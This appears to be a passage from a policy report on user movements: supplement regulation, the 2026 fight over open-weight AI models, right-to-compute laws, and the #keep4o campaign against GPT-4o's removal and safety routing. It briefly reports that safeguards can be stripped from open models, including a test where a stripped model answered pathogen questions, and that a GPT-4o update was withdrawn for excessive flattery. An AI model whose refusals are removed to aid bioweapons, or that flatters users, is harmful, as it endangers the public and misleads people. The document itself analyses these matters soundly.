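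The result has disappointed much of the industry. Sherman (2026), in *Mid-year 2026*, describes active oversight instead of the golden age many companies had expected. In August 2026 the FDA proposed requiring companies to notify it when they decide for themselves that a substance is "generally recognized as safe" (Masterson 2026, *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications*). Notification is currently voluntary, and some supplement makers have used the category to introduce new ingredients without the 75-day notice. Zywicki (2026), in *FDA's Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again*, accuses the same administration of paternalism over drug advertising.

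These policies are less surprising if the movement distrusts large companies as well as regulators. RAPS's *Dietary Supplements and Public Safety*, which defends the 1994 Act, attributes supplements' popularity before the Act passed partly to public distrust of government, the healthcare system and large corporations. In 1994 that distrust worked against the FDA, but it can also lead people to support rules on what companies put in food.

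The industry is divided too. Under the 1994 Act, a company generally cannot sell a substance as a supplement if another company had already begun testing it publicly as a drug. In September 2026, Representative Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the Dietary Supplement Innovation Act to narrow that exclusion (Daniells 2026, *New bill seeks to fix drug preclusion provision*). Some trade associations welcomed it. The president of the Natural Products Association explains that his group opposes the bill because it would add the exclusion to the list of acts federal law prohibits (Fabricant 2026, *Drug preclusion*).

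Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Stern (2026), in *Supplement groups seek bipartisan progress after midterms*, expects mandatory product listing to become contentious. A 2022 proposal would have required companies to tell the FDA the name, ingredients and label of every supplement they sold. The agency has no complete list of supplements, so it can't easily find every product that contains a dangerous ingredient.

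Safety figures give some support to both sides. *Pharmacokinetics of vitamin dosage forms* reports nearly 50,000 cases of vitamin toxicity a year at American poison centres, and that 58.5% of adults had taken a supplement in the previous month. Many calls to poison centres are about small children who swallowed something and came to no harm. In 1991, when the market was much smaller, the centres were already receiving more than 50,000 calls a year about vitamins and minerals.

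Andrew Geller and colleagues (2015), at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the FDA, estimated that supplements send about 23,000 Americans to emergency departments each year, or roughly one visit for every 6,500 adult users. Young adults who had taken weight-loss or energy products made up many of the cases, so their risk is higher than the average. American hospitals that study serious liver injuries caused by medicines and supplements attributed 20% of their cases to supplements in 2010–2012, up from 7% in 2004–2005. These figures don't measure the risk to a typical user, because the hospitals enrol only people who are already ill.

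Mandatory product listing would help show what supplement users are fighting for, because it would leave every lawful product on sale. The Council for Responsible Nutrition has supported it, while the Natural Products Association and the Alliance for Natural Health, a health-freedom group, have opposed it. Opponents argue that a list would make it easier for the FDA to choose products to remove. Users who share that fear have their own reason to write to Congress, but companies would bear the direct cost of a listing rule.

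## Who defends open-weight AI models, and how many of them are users?

In July 2026 a group of companies published an open letter asking American policymakers not to restrict open-weight AI models. More than 270 organisations eventually signed it, but no private individuals did. In 1994, by contrast, GNC's shops gave customers printed letters to sign in defence of vitamins. Many people run open-weight models on their own computers, and some activists rely on them for their safety, but so far these users have mostly contributed arguments, while companies have provided the signatures and the access to officials.

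### What a limit could restrict

A government that wanted to limit open-weight models could require developers to pass a test or get a licence before releasing the weights. It could regulate hosts, including download sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies that rent out computers to run models. It could also ban people from downloading or using certain models, or bar models from particular countries regardless of their capabilities.

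A rule on releasing models binds a small number of developers, and the only effect users notice is that some models are never released. A ban on use would regulate what users do. It would be fairly easy to enforce in companies that have auditors but nearly impossible to enforce against people running models at home.

Safety rules for the largest models are easiest to apply to the companies that host them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model that the American startup Reflection AI released in October 2026. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights would fill about 250 gigabytes, and a typical laptop has 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory. Most people who want to run Beam will have to rent servers, and the owners can refuse them. Home users mostly run much smaller models, for which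 they need nobody's permission.

Nobody can withdraw a model's weights after release. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its closed models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. They stayed off for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). If the weights had been public, thousands of copies would have kept running.

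Both sides can cite that episode. Officials who find a dangerous fault in a hosted model can have it shut down within a day, but that also means paying customers can lose a tool overnight over a dispute that doesn't involve them.

### What American officials considered

In mid-July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model. Within days, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration were again looking for ways to keep such models out. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding Chinese AI labs to its Entity List, which would have cut off American companies that had no licence. The White House had considered letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Security agencies had discussed an official warning,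 and Commerce had circulated draft supply-chain rules. Officials who feared the measures would stifle innovation stopped all four, but some of them had since left.

None of these measures targeted people running models at home. The hosting order would have affected them only indirectly, because few cloud companies would accept open-ended liability for someone else's model.

The officials had several motives and did not always separate them. Some worried about cyberattacks. Others accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over what he called theft. On July 23, the British and American government testing institutes reported that K3's cyber skills were significantly below those of other frontier models (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)). That weakened the case for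 urgent action against K3, though a successor could close the gap.

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". One source told Axios that leading labs or their allies brought officials an idea for banning open models every three to five months. The source is anonymous and named no lab. But on July 22, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open weights, and both would gain customers if rivals' open models disappeared.

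Chinese policy could also cut off users' supply. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, noted that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models, a decision over which American users have no vote.

### The letter of July 24

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that open weights lower costs, encourage competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. It concedes that they carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of the weights and nobody can easily trace modified copies. It responds that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers', and that outside researchers find flaws that a single company would miss. It also defends ordinary distillation, which many of its signatories use.

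The letter had 25 signatories in the version Nvidia posted, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 32 when Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) appeared, and 77 a few days later in PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026). By August 2 it had 235 (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Microsoft, which coordinated the letter, closed the list soon afterwards at more than 270.

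OpenAI and Google were not among the first 25 signatories. Axios reported that they joined over the following weekend, although Xinhua already listed OpenAI among the 32 signatories of July 24. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, thinks the two companies changed their minds because news coverage had come to focus on their absence. They may also have had few objections to the text. The letter asks the government to avoid "premature restrictions" but does not ask anyone to publish a model, so a company that sells mostly closed models could sign without having to open them. Two days before the letter, OpenAI told Axios that Chinese progress was no argument against openness, but also called for a national framework to evaluate new models.

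### Anthropic's position

Anthropic did not sign. On July 27 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter limits on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

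Amodei rejected the signatories' claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using easily obtained materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. He wanted tests to settle such questions before a model's release.

Masnick objected that Anthropic wanted to ban "everything that makes them good" while denying that it wanted a ban. The objection has some force, because the result depends on how testers treat removable safeguards. Suppose a model can explain how to make a pathogen but refuses to. It might pass as a closed service, because the company can keep the refusals in place and watch for abuse. If the model is open and testers first strip its safeguards, as a malicious user would, it fails. A rule that treats both kinds alike could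 therefore keep the most capable open models off the market. Defenders of testing can answer that the test is meant to do this, and that models without such knowledge would still pass.

Anthropic has a commercial interest too, since it has released no open-weight models. That is a reason to check its arguments, just as Nvidia's sales of chips to people who run open models are a reason to check Nvidia's.

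### What the government did next

In early August the White House settled on a voluntary review of new frontier models before release, and left open models out of it. The framework is not public, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that it includes a clause stating that nothing in it restricts open models after release. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. The timing supports him, but Sacks and other opponents of restriction had been making the same case from inside the president's circle for much longer.

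The exclusion left unsettled the status of Chinese models, which many American companies want because they are cheap. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that there was "a huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. By mid-October the administration had not put any Chinese lab on the Entity List over the dispute, Zhou reports. Members of Congress had proposed narrower limits. A House bill of October 1, H.R. 10670, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. A clause in the Senate's defence bill would similarly restrict the Defense Department, and would also cover models fine-tuned or distilled from the listed Chinese ones.

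These proposals would still allow private individuals to download any model. But they could reduce people's options, because a software company that hopes for government contracts may drop Chinese models from all its products.

### Who signed?

The final list of signatories in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has 273 names. Many signatories both sell AI and use it, so any division into sellers and users is approximate.

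| Group | Examples | What open weights do for them |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers and cloud companies | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon, CoreWeave | People who run open models buy chips or rent servers |
| Developers of open models | Meta, Mistral, Reflection, Black Forest Labs | Open models are their product, or attract customers to it |
| Makers of tools for running and adapting models | Hugging Face, Ollama, LM Studio, Unsloth | Their tools are useless without models to run |
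| Investors and their lobbies | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, American Innovators Network | The startups they fund get cheaper AI |
| Businesses that mainly sell something else | DoorDash, Spotify, Siemens, Uber | They save money and can change supplier |
| Foundations, research groups and communities | The Linux Foundation, Mozilla, EleutherAI, AI Tinkerers | They can study, teach and build with the models |

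Sellers of AI, computing and software tools make up most of the list. About thirty signatories are mainly business users, depending on how one classifies ordinary software companies. Only about a dozen, or roughly one in twenty, are foundations, research groups or communities. The 273 signatories are also not all independent of one another. GitHub belongs to Microsoft and Red Hat to IBM, and all four signed. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator signed alongside a lobby group they helped to launch.

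Businesses that use open-weight models have a stake as users. A delivery company that has built its customer service on a Chinese model would have to rebuild that service if hosting the model became illegal. But its complaint is about cost and dependence on a supplier, which is closer to Henry Ford II's objection to air bags than to motorcyclists' objection to helmets.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, comes closest to speaking for ordinary users. It has long earned most of its income from a search deal with Google, which has a stake in AI. But Mozilla was on the list before Google was, and had been arguing for open models for years. In 2023 it published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, whose signatories included individual researchers and campaigners. In March 2024 it and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, urged the White House and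 Congress to use "great caution" in regulating open models (Mozilla (2024)). That July the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended monitoring the risks of open-weight models without restricting the models. Mozilla's record of advocacy is good evidence that it would have taken this position without the 2026 letter.

### Dissidents, researchers and home users

No civil-liberties organisation signed the letter, though several have argued for open-weight models separately. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy), Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation describes a dissident who needs to plan a protest overnight. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company receives her questions, and a government could demand them or a spy could steal them, whereas nobody else sees them if she runs a model on her own laptop. Gladstein adds that closed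 services generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people, while anyone can download a free model.

He has practical experience of this, as the foundation has given AI assistants to dozens of leading activists in the past year, including some from Serbia, Afghanistan and Venezuela. Activists have used such tools to build apps for prisoners' families and ways to communicate during government internet shutdowns. Dozens of people is a small group to support a worldwide argument, but a right to private communication does not depend on how many people urgently need it at any moment.

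Gladstein's weakest claim is that open weights already give activists this protection. He admits that local AI is in its early stages and that models small enough for a phone cannot power the assistants activists need. An activist who wants a stronger open model has to rent a server and trust its owner. Open weights at least give her many hosts to choose from, so she can pick one in a country whose government has no interest in her. Gladstein also writes that Nvidia, which sells AI chips, has acquired Hugging Face, the main place where activists find these models.

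Access Now, a digital-rights group that runs a round-the-clock security helpline for activists and journalists, bases its case for openness on control more than secrecy. *Openness in AI development* (Giandana Gigena, 2026) presents projects to show that openness can increase people's agency over AI and lead to long-term independence. On this view, a community that can change a model has a say in how it works, while customers of a closed service can only accept the product or leave. The argument is strongest for groups that have engineers and servers, since most people cannot retrain a model and would depend on someone else to do it for them.

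The ACLU makes a related argument that openness benefits democracy and civil liberties, partly through open scientific research. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem" for his research, because scientists can take open models apart in ways that closed companies do not allow. Researchers like him are themselves users, and a rule restricting model releases could stop them from studying a model, including its dangers.

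The largest group of defenders is probably people who run models at home for privacy, for fun, to save money, or because they want a model that refuses less. Nobody has a good count of them. Similarweb figures quoted by PPC Land put the Chinese company DeepSeek at 4% of AI platform traffic in June 2026, but they measure visits to online services and miss anyone running a downloaded copy. Download totals can overcount users, because one company's automated systems can fetch the same model thousands of times. The best-known forum for these users, Reddit's LocalLLaMA, already had several hundred thousand members in 2025, but joining takes one click and requires no commitment.

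These hobbyists have a forum but no association with officers who could sign a letter or testify. ABATE, by contrast, has state chapters, dues and a rally calendar. The companies that make the hobbyists' software, such as Ollama and LM Studio, signed in July, as did AI Tinkerers, a network of meetups. If officials proposed a rule that reached home computers, the hobbyists could probably organise quickly, as the cypherpunks did against the Clipper chip. No one has tested this yet, because the 2026 proposals were aimed at companies.

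### The safety case for limits

The worst harms from open-weight models would fall on strangers, as with the abuse images that encryption can hide. A developer who publishes a dangerous model makes a permanent choice for everyone without asking them. Özcan, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, calls each new release without proper standards "another uncontrolled experiment on the public".

Suppose, to illustrate the value of monitoring, that ten million people use a model, and one in a million of them wants to cause a mass killing and would succeed with its help. If the company that runs the model notices and blocks nine of these ten people, one succeeds. If the weights are public, nobody monitors its use and all ten succeed. These numbers are invented, and the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that these people need the model's help. If they could get the same help from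 a library or another model, blocking nine of them would prevent nothing.

People do remove safeguards. MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked an open Chinese model with its safeguards removed about making poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. This proves that the refusals were gone, but not that the answer was correct or that a novice could have acted on it.

MacCarthy opposes banning open weights as a category. He wants the government to test open and closed models alike and outlaw those that fail. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, reached an outside company's systems during a security test because of a contractor's mistake. Meta plans to publish the weights of a later version, 1.2, and MacCarthy thinks this should not excuse it from the same tests. He would enforce bans on failed models through download sites and cloud companies, and he compares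 the claim that only criminals would keep banned models to the slogan that only outlaws would have guns. *Beyond the Binary* proposes letting developers release more of a model as they demonstrate that it is safer.

The gun comparison supports MacCarthy's argument about large models, because the data centres that run them are hard to hide, like gun factories. But a model that fits on a laptop is more like the design files for a printed gun, which one person can copy to a thousand others for free, so the comparison weakens his argument about small models. MacCarthy acknowledges that American law doesn't reach foreign hosts, and proposes international agreements to address this, starting with China.

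Opponents of limits reply with several arguments. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting access really controls a capability or only decides who can use it easily. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that precaution would leave people dependent on a few firms that charge for access. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, argues in *Openness Made All of This Possible* that labelling and evaluating open models protects people better than shutting them out. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* compares a ban on Chinese models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices.

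These replies work well against a ban on models by nationality. A model's Chinese origin doesn't make it harmful if it has no dangerous skills, and blocking it would deprive users of a cheap and useful tool. The replies work less well against testing the most capable models before release. The Open Source Initiative itself recommends evaluation, though it might not accept a binding test. The answer to R Street's question about control also depends on whether a dangerous model is already public. Before the first one becomes public, a limit may keep the capability out of reach for months or years. Afterwards, it mostly burdens people who obey it.

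The two sides would come closer if they agreed on how much an open model adds to what an attacker can already do. For computer attacks, defenders can use the same model to find and repair weaknesses, so the signatories' argument about equal access is plausible. In biology, defenders cannot protect a population quickly, so Amodei's objection is stronger. A rule limited to biological danger would therefore be the best justified, and would probably affect the fewest users.

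### SB 1047

In 2024 California fought over a broader rule, state senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The attorney general could have sued developers for violations.

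Open-model developers asked how anyone could shut down copies on other people's machines. Wiener amended the bill so that the shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, and so that anyone who spent more than $10 million on further training became responsible for the new version. Critics still feared that a company liable for what strangers did with its weights would stop publishing them. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, and Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face raised concerns. After securing amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

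The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. He did not base his decision on the rights of people who run open models, so the veto is poor evidence of those users' influence. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but has no shutdown requirement.

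### Right-to-compute laws

SB 1047's opponents had to defeat a particular bill, while a right-to-compute law is meant to protect users and companies in advance by requiring the government to justify any limit on owning or using computing tools.

Montana passed the first such law, the Montana Right to Compute Act, in 2025, sponsored by Republican state senator Daniel Zolnikov. Under the Act, any government restriction on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The Act defines computing resources very broadly, including hardware, software, algorithms, encryption and machine learning. Compelling interests include stopping fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes, and dealing with nuisances from data centres. The Act also requires a risk-management policy where AI controls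 critical infrastructure.

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association in which mostly conservative state legislators and companies write model bills together, offers a Right to Compute Act with a similar test. Ohio legislators introduced their own version, House Bill 392, in the session that runs through 2026. In New Hampshire, supporters proposed putting the right in the state constitution. A constitutional right would be much stronger, because a legislature can override its own ordinary statutes. If Montana's legislators later enacted a specific law on AI testing, courts would normally apply it over the state's existing act, which mainly constrains state agencies and local governments.

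Suppose a Montana agency forbade anyone to publish or host the weights of a very large model until a laboratory had tested whether the model could help a novice make a pathogen. Under the usual standard for economic regulation, a court would ask little more than whether the rule was reasonable, and the agency would probably win. Under the Act, the court would review the rule more strictly.

| Question for the court | The agency's best answer | The challenger's best answer |
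|---|---|---|
| Does the rule limit the use of computing tools for lawful purposes? | It binds publishers and hosts, and users may run any tested model | Models are software, and users lose every model that nobody has tested |
| Is the interest compelling? | Few interests matter more than preventing an epidemic | None worth making |
| Is the rule demonstrably necessary? | Users can strip safeguards, and nobody can recall the weights | Montanans can download the same file from a host in another state |
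| Is it narrowly tailored? | It covers a few models and one danger | The state could screen orders for genetic material instead |

The agency would be most likely to lose on necessity. A state rule cannot keep a file out of Montana while people elsewhere may publish it, and to meet the word "demonstrably" the agency would need evidence about a disaster that has not happened. A national testing rule would achieve more, but the Act does not bind federal agencies. A challenge to a national rule would have to rely on the Constitution, and Vagle (2026) concludes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether model weights count as speech. The Act also would not help someone whose chatbot refuses a request, because it limits governments, not companies.

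Users had little part in writing these laws. ALEC's members are legislators and businesses. Most of its money comes from companies, trade associations and foundations, while legislators pay small dues, so it fails both the membership test and the funding test. Haltia.AI, an AI company, has led an online campaign for the right to compute. The Frontier Institute, which promoted Montana's Act, is a free-market research and advocacy group, not a club of people who run models.

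The demands came from the same circle. In 2023 Zolnikov sponsored a Montana law protecting cryptocurrency miners from local restrictions, and the broad language of the 2025 Act suits miners and data-centre owners at least as well as hobbyists. There is better evidence that Zolnikov is willing to oppose industry, since in 2023 he also sponsored the state's consumer privacy law, which limits what companies may do with personal data. His interest in individual liberty seems genuine. But the Act imposes no requirements on technology companies outside critical infrastructure, so supporting it doesn't show that someone would side with users against a seller.

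These results are weak evidence of a users' movement, but they don't prove astroturfing, because ALEC and the Frontier Institute argue openly for less regulation. Their motives also matter little to the people the law protects. A Montanan who runs a small model at home could already invoke the Act against a county ordinance, even if no users like her had asked for it.

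## How have users resisted refusals and safety changes in AI chatbots?

Right-to-compute laws do not bind the companies that run chatbots, and those companies can change or withdraw a model for every customer at once, without a vote or a public hearing. Even so, users' complaints have more than once led a company to restore something it had removed.

An early case involved Replika, an app that lets people talk to a personalised AI companion. Its maker removed erotic role-play in February 2023, the same month that Italy's data-protection authority acted against the app, partly over risks to children. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reviews research in which users likened the change to their companion's death and accused the company of betrayal. In March the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February, but not for newer users.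 Reactance theory would predict the most anger among the earlier users, because they had lost something they already had.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for the next 451 days. Many users liked its warm, chatty manner. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering and agreeable.

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that there was no notice period and that old conversations reopened in GPT-5. OpenAI made the change mainly to replace a confusing menu of models with one that chose the right level of effort by itself, not for safety, although it also credited GPT-5 with reducing unhealthy emotional reliance.

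Complaints filled ChatGPT's main Reddit forum almost at once. Users had lost a tool they had built their work around or, for some, something closer to a friend. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes from one such user, who credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression.

The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for people on the $20-a-month plan. By August 12 every paying customer had it, and Altman had pledged "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. Altman called the sudden removal a mistake in a post that Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) reproduces. In the part of the post that Kellogg shared in *Bluesky Thread* (2025),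 Altman wrote that most users can tell reality from role-play but a small percentage cannot, and that treating adults like adults would sometimes mean pushing back on what they ask for.

Free users, the great majority, did not get GPT-4o back. OpenAI had restored it only for customers who could cancel a subscription.

### Rerouting sensitive conversations

In late August 2025, the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced parental controls. OpenAI would also start passing conversations in which its system detected signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI's tests had found that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

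By late September, GPT-4o users had noticed other models answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, responded that OpenAI was testing this switching on "sensitive and emotional topics", that the system judged each message separately, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

The router is both a device lock and a paternalistic rule, because an automatic check determines, for the user's own good, whether the chosen product will do the job. Like a printer that inspects every design, it affects people who have nothing wrong with them. It also affected customers who were paying specifically to use GPT-4o. The protest, which began in August over a product change, was now also about a safety rule.

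Like software that scans messages for abuse images, the router is designed to detect something rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or 150 in every 100,000, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Among 100,000 users, a router that caught 90% of these people and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would correctly reroute 135 people and needlessly reroute about 1,000. Most people rerouted needlessly would get one answer from a different model, which is a minor inconvenience compared with the benefit of reaching 135 people in danger. But someone who talks to GPT-4o every evening about loneliness might trigger the router constantly and hardly be able to use the model they chose.

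The campaign's survey supports part of this complaint. Among respondents who used GPT-4o as a disability aid, 79% said that routing made it harder or impossible to use, according to a press release from the #keep4o community (2026). Volunteers ran the survey and people who cared about the model answered it, so the percentage does not describe ChatGPT's users in general. It does show that the people who relied most on GPT-4o noticed the router and disliked it.

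In October Altman conceded that OpenAI had made ChatGPT quite restrictive out of caution about mental health, and that this made it less enjoyable for many users without mental health problems. He promised to relax the restrictions. According to the campaign, he also said in a livestream late that month that OpenAI had no plans to retire GPT-4o.

### The retirement of February 2026

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. According to the company, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had more personality and let users adjust it, and "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI said retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used.

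The announcement did not mention lawsuits or any danger from GPT-4o. Small (2026), writing in Entrepreneur, listed wrongful-death suits among the company's reasons, and OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, treats the retirement as a response to them. That is plausible. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the company kept the model available to software developers, which it would hardly have done if it thought GPT-4o too dangerous to run at all, but might have done if it was worried about lawsuits over its own chatbot.

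The campaign called the 0.1% figure a manufactured statistic because most of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users were on the free plan and could not choose GPT-4o. The objection is partly fair. If the figure covers all 800 million users, it represents up to 800,000 people, or about 2% of subscribers if one user in twenty pays. Routing and the change of default had presumably lowered the number too. But even 2% is a small minority of the people who could have chosen the model.

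The campaign had a stronger case about the short notice. OpenAI gave fifteen days, and people who had built a business or a routine around the model could reasonably think this was not "plenty". Organisers demanded that OpenAI restore the model, publish its weights and apologise, and they threatened a mass cancellation on February 13. More than 21,000 people signed a petition, Small reports, but OpenAI still went ahead.

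The protesters won in August and lost in February partly because OpenAI had changed who was protesting. In August it surprised every paying user at once, including programmers and writers who wanted their old tools back for a few more months. By February most of them had switched to newer models, and the friendlier tone of those models had satisfied others. The remaining protesters cared more, but there were far fewer of them, and losing them would do little harm to a company selling to hundreds of millions of people.

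Contempt from some OpenAI staff probably helped keep the remaining #Keep4o members together. In November 2025 an employee who posts as roon wrote of GPT-4o, "I hope it dies soon", then later deleted the post. In January another staff member advertised a beach "funeral" for the model. #Keep4o's members could quote these insults directly, whereas gun owners had been told for decades by their magazine that politicians despised them.

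The campaign continued after the model's retirement. In May 2026 the #Keep4o Community (2026) published a case file proposing that OpenAI keep the model unchanged for subscribers who paid an extra fee, with a daily cap on use. This would address the cost argument, because an unchanged model needs no further training and the cap limits computing costs, but not the safety argument, because the subscribers would be the people most attached to the model. The community also noted that Anthropic had kept an older model, Claude Opus 3, available to paying users.

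By October some members were asking only for the weights. 凤凰网's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a plan by a supporter, BlueBeba, for OpenAI to release the finished model as an archive without its training data or methods. The author compared this to keeping a cooked dish without asking for the recipe. An OpenAI developer has explained that random factors in training shape a model's personality, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*. If so, keeping the weights is the only way to preserve GPT-4o, because OpenAI could not train the same character again. Publishing them would also let people run the model permanently without any router redirecting their messages. OpenAI also plans to remove GPT-4o from its developer service on January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown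 Is January 14* (2026).

### What the protesters wrote

Lai collected all 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from August 6 to 14, 2025, the week of GPT-4o's first removal. The posts came from 381 accounts. Two researchers read each post and labelled it for ten kinds of attachment or dependence. About 13% of the posts described depending on GPT-4o for work or other tasks, and about 27% described a relationship with it. Only 6% did both, and more than half did neither.

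She then tested whether people who felt that OpenAI had taken away their choice were more likely to write about rights. A program searched for words about lost choice and scored each post from 0 (none) to 3 (words such as "forced" or "imposed"). It also searched for words about rights and consent, and separately for words about grief and friendship.

Of the posts that mentioned lost choice at all, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The ratio of these shares (the risk ratio) was 1.85, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.28 to 2.68. It was 2.05 (1.42 to 2.97) for posts scoring 2 or 3. Lost choice had no clear link with the language of grief (risk ratio 1.12, 0.64 to 1.96).

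| Score for lost choice | Posts | Share using the language of rights | Share using the language of grief or friendship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 (none or implied) | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| 2 (explicit) | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| 3 (coercive) | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

The ratio of 2.05 comes entirely from the last row. Sixteen of the 31 posts in that row used the language of rights, while explicit mentions of lost choice without words like "forced" made no difference. Ten accounts wrote 28% of all the posts, so a few prolific people could have written most of the sixteen. Confidence intervals that treat every post as independent are therefore probably too narrow. The word search found at most about one in six of the posts that human readers thought were about lost choice.

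Lai therefore treats the results as associations and the jump in the last row as suggestive. The campaign, however, said in its press release that her analysis "proves" the uprising was predictable and that a user whose choice is violated is twice as likely to join the resistance. Everyone in her sample had already joined, so the study cannot show what makes people join. Her results fit the theory of reactance, but they may also arise because people already inclined to argue about rights are more likely to write "forced".

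Lai's reading of the posts helps explain a puzzle in Hirschman's account of exit and voice: why customers who could easily switch would protest so hard. For many of them, switching would not have solved the problem. One user, who had named the companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A rival's chatbot could do the same tasks, but only OpenAI could provide the same companion.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, covered a much longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu gathered 61,846 original posts with the same hashtag, in 38 languages, from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten each. GPT-4o mini, a small AI model, sorted the posts into categories that Wu had defined. Wu's percentages refer to the 57,419 posts that the model rated clear enough to classify, or to subsets of them.

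Safety changes were a grievance, but a secondary one. About 7.9% of the posts were mainly about routing, safety mechanisms and other interventions in the model's behavior, and 9.7% were mainly about user rights and AI governance. More posts focused on trust in OpenAI (15.3%) or experiences with GPT-4o (14.9%).

The shares are larger among the 27,560 posts that made an explicit demand, of which 21% called for OpenAI to stop or reverse its interventions in the model's behaviour and 20% called for more control over which model to use. The most common demands were for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility (46%) and to restore or keep access (42%). Only 3.5% asked for long-term preservation or independent use, such as open weights, although the organisers had made this one of their three demands. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a relationship with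 it and 29% cited users' rights.

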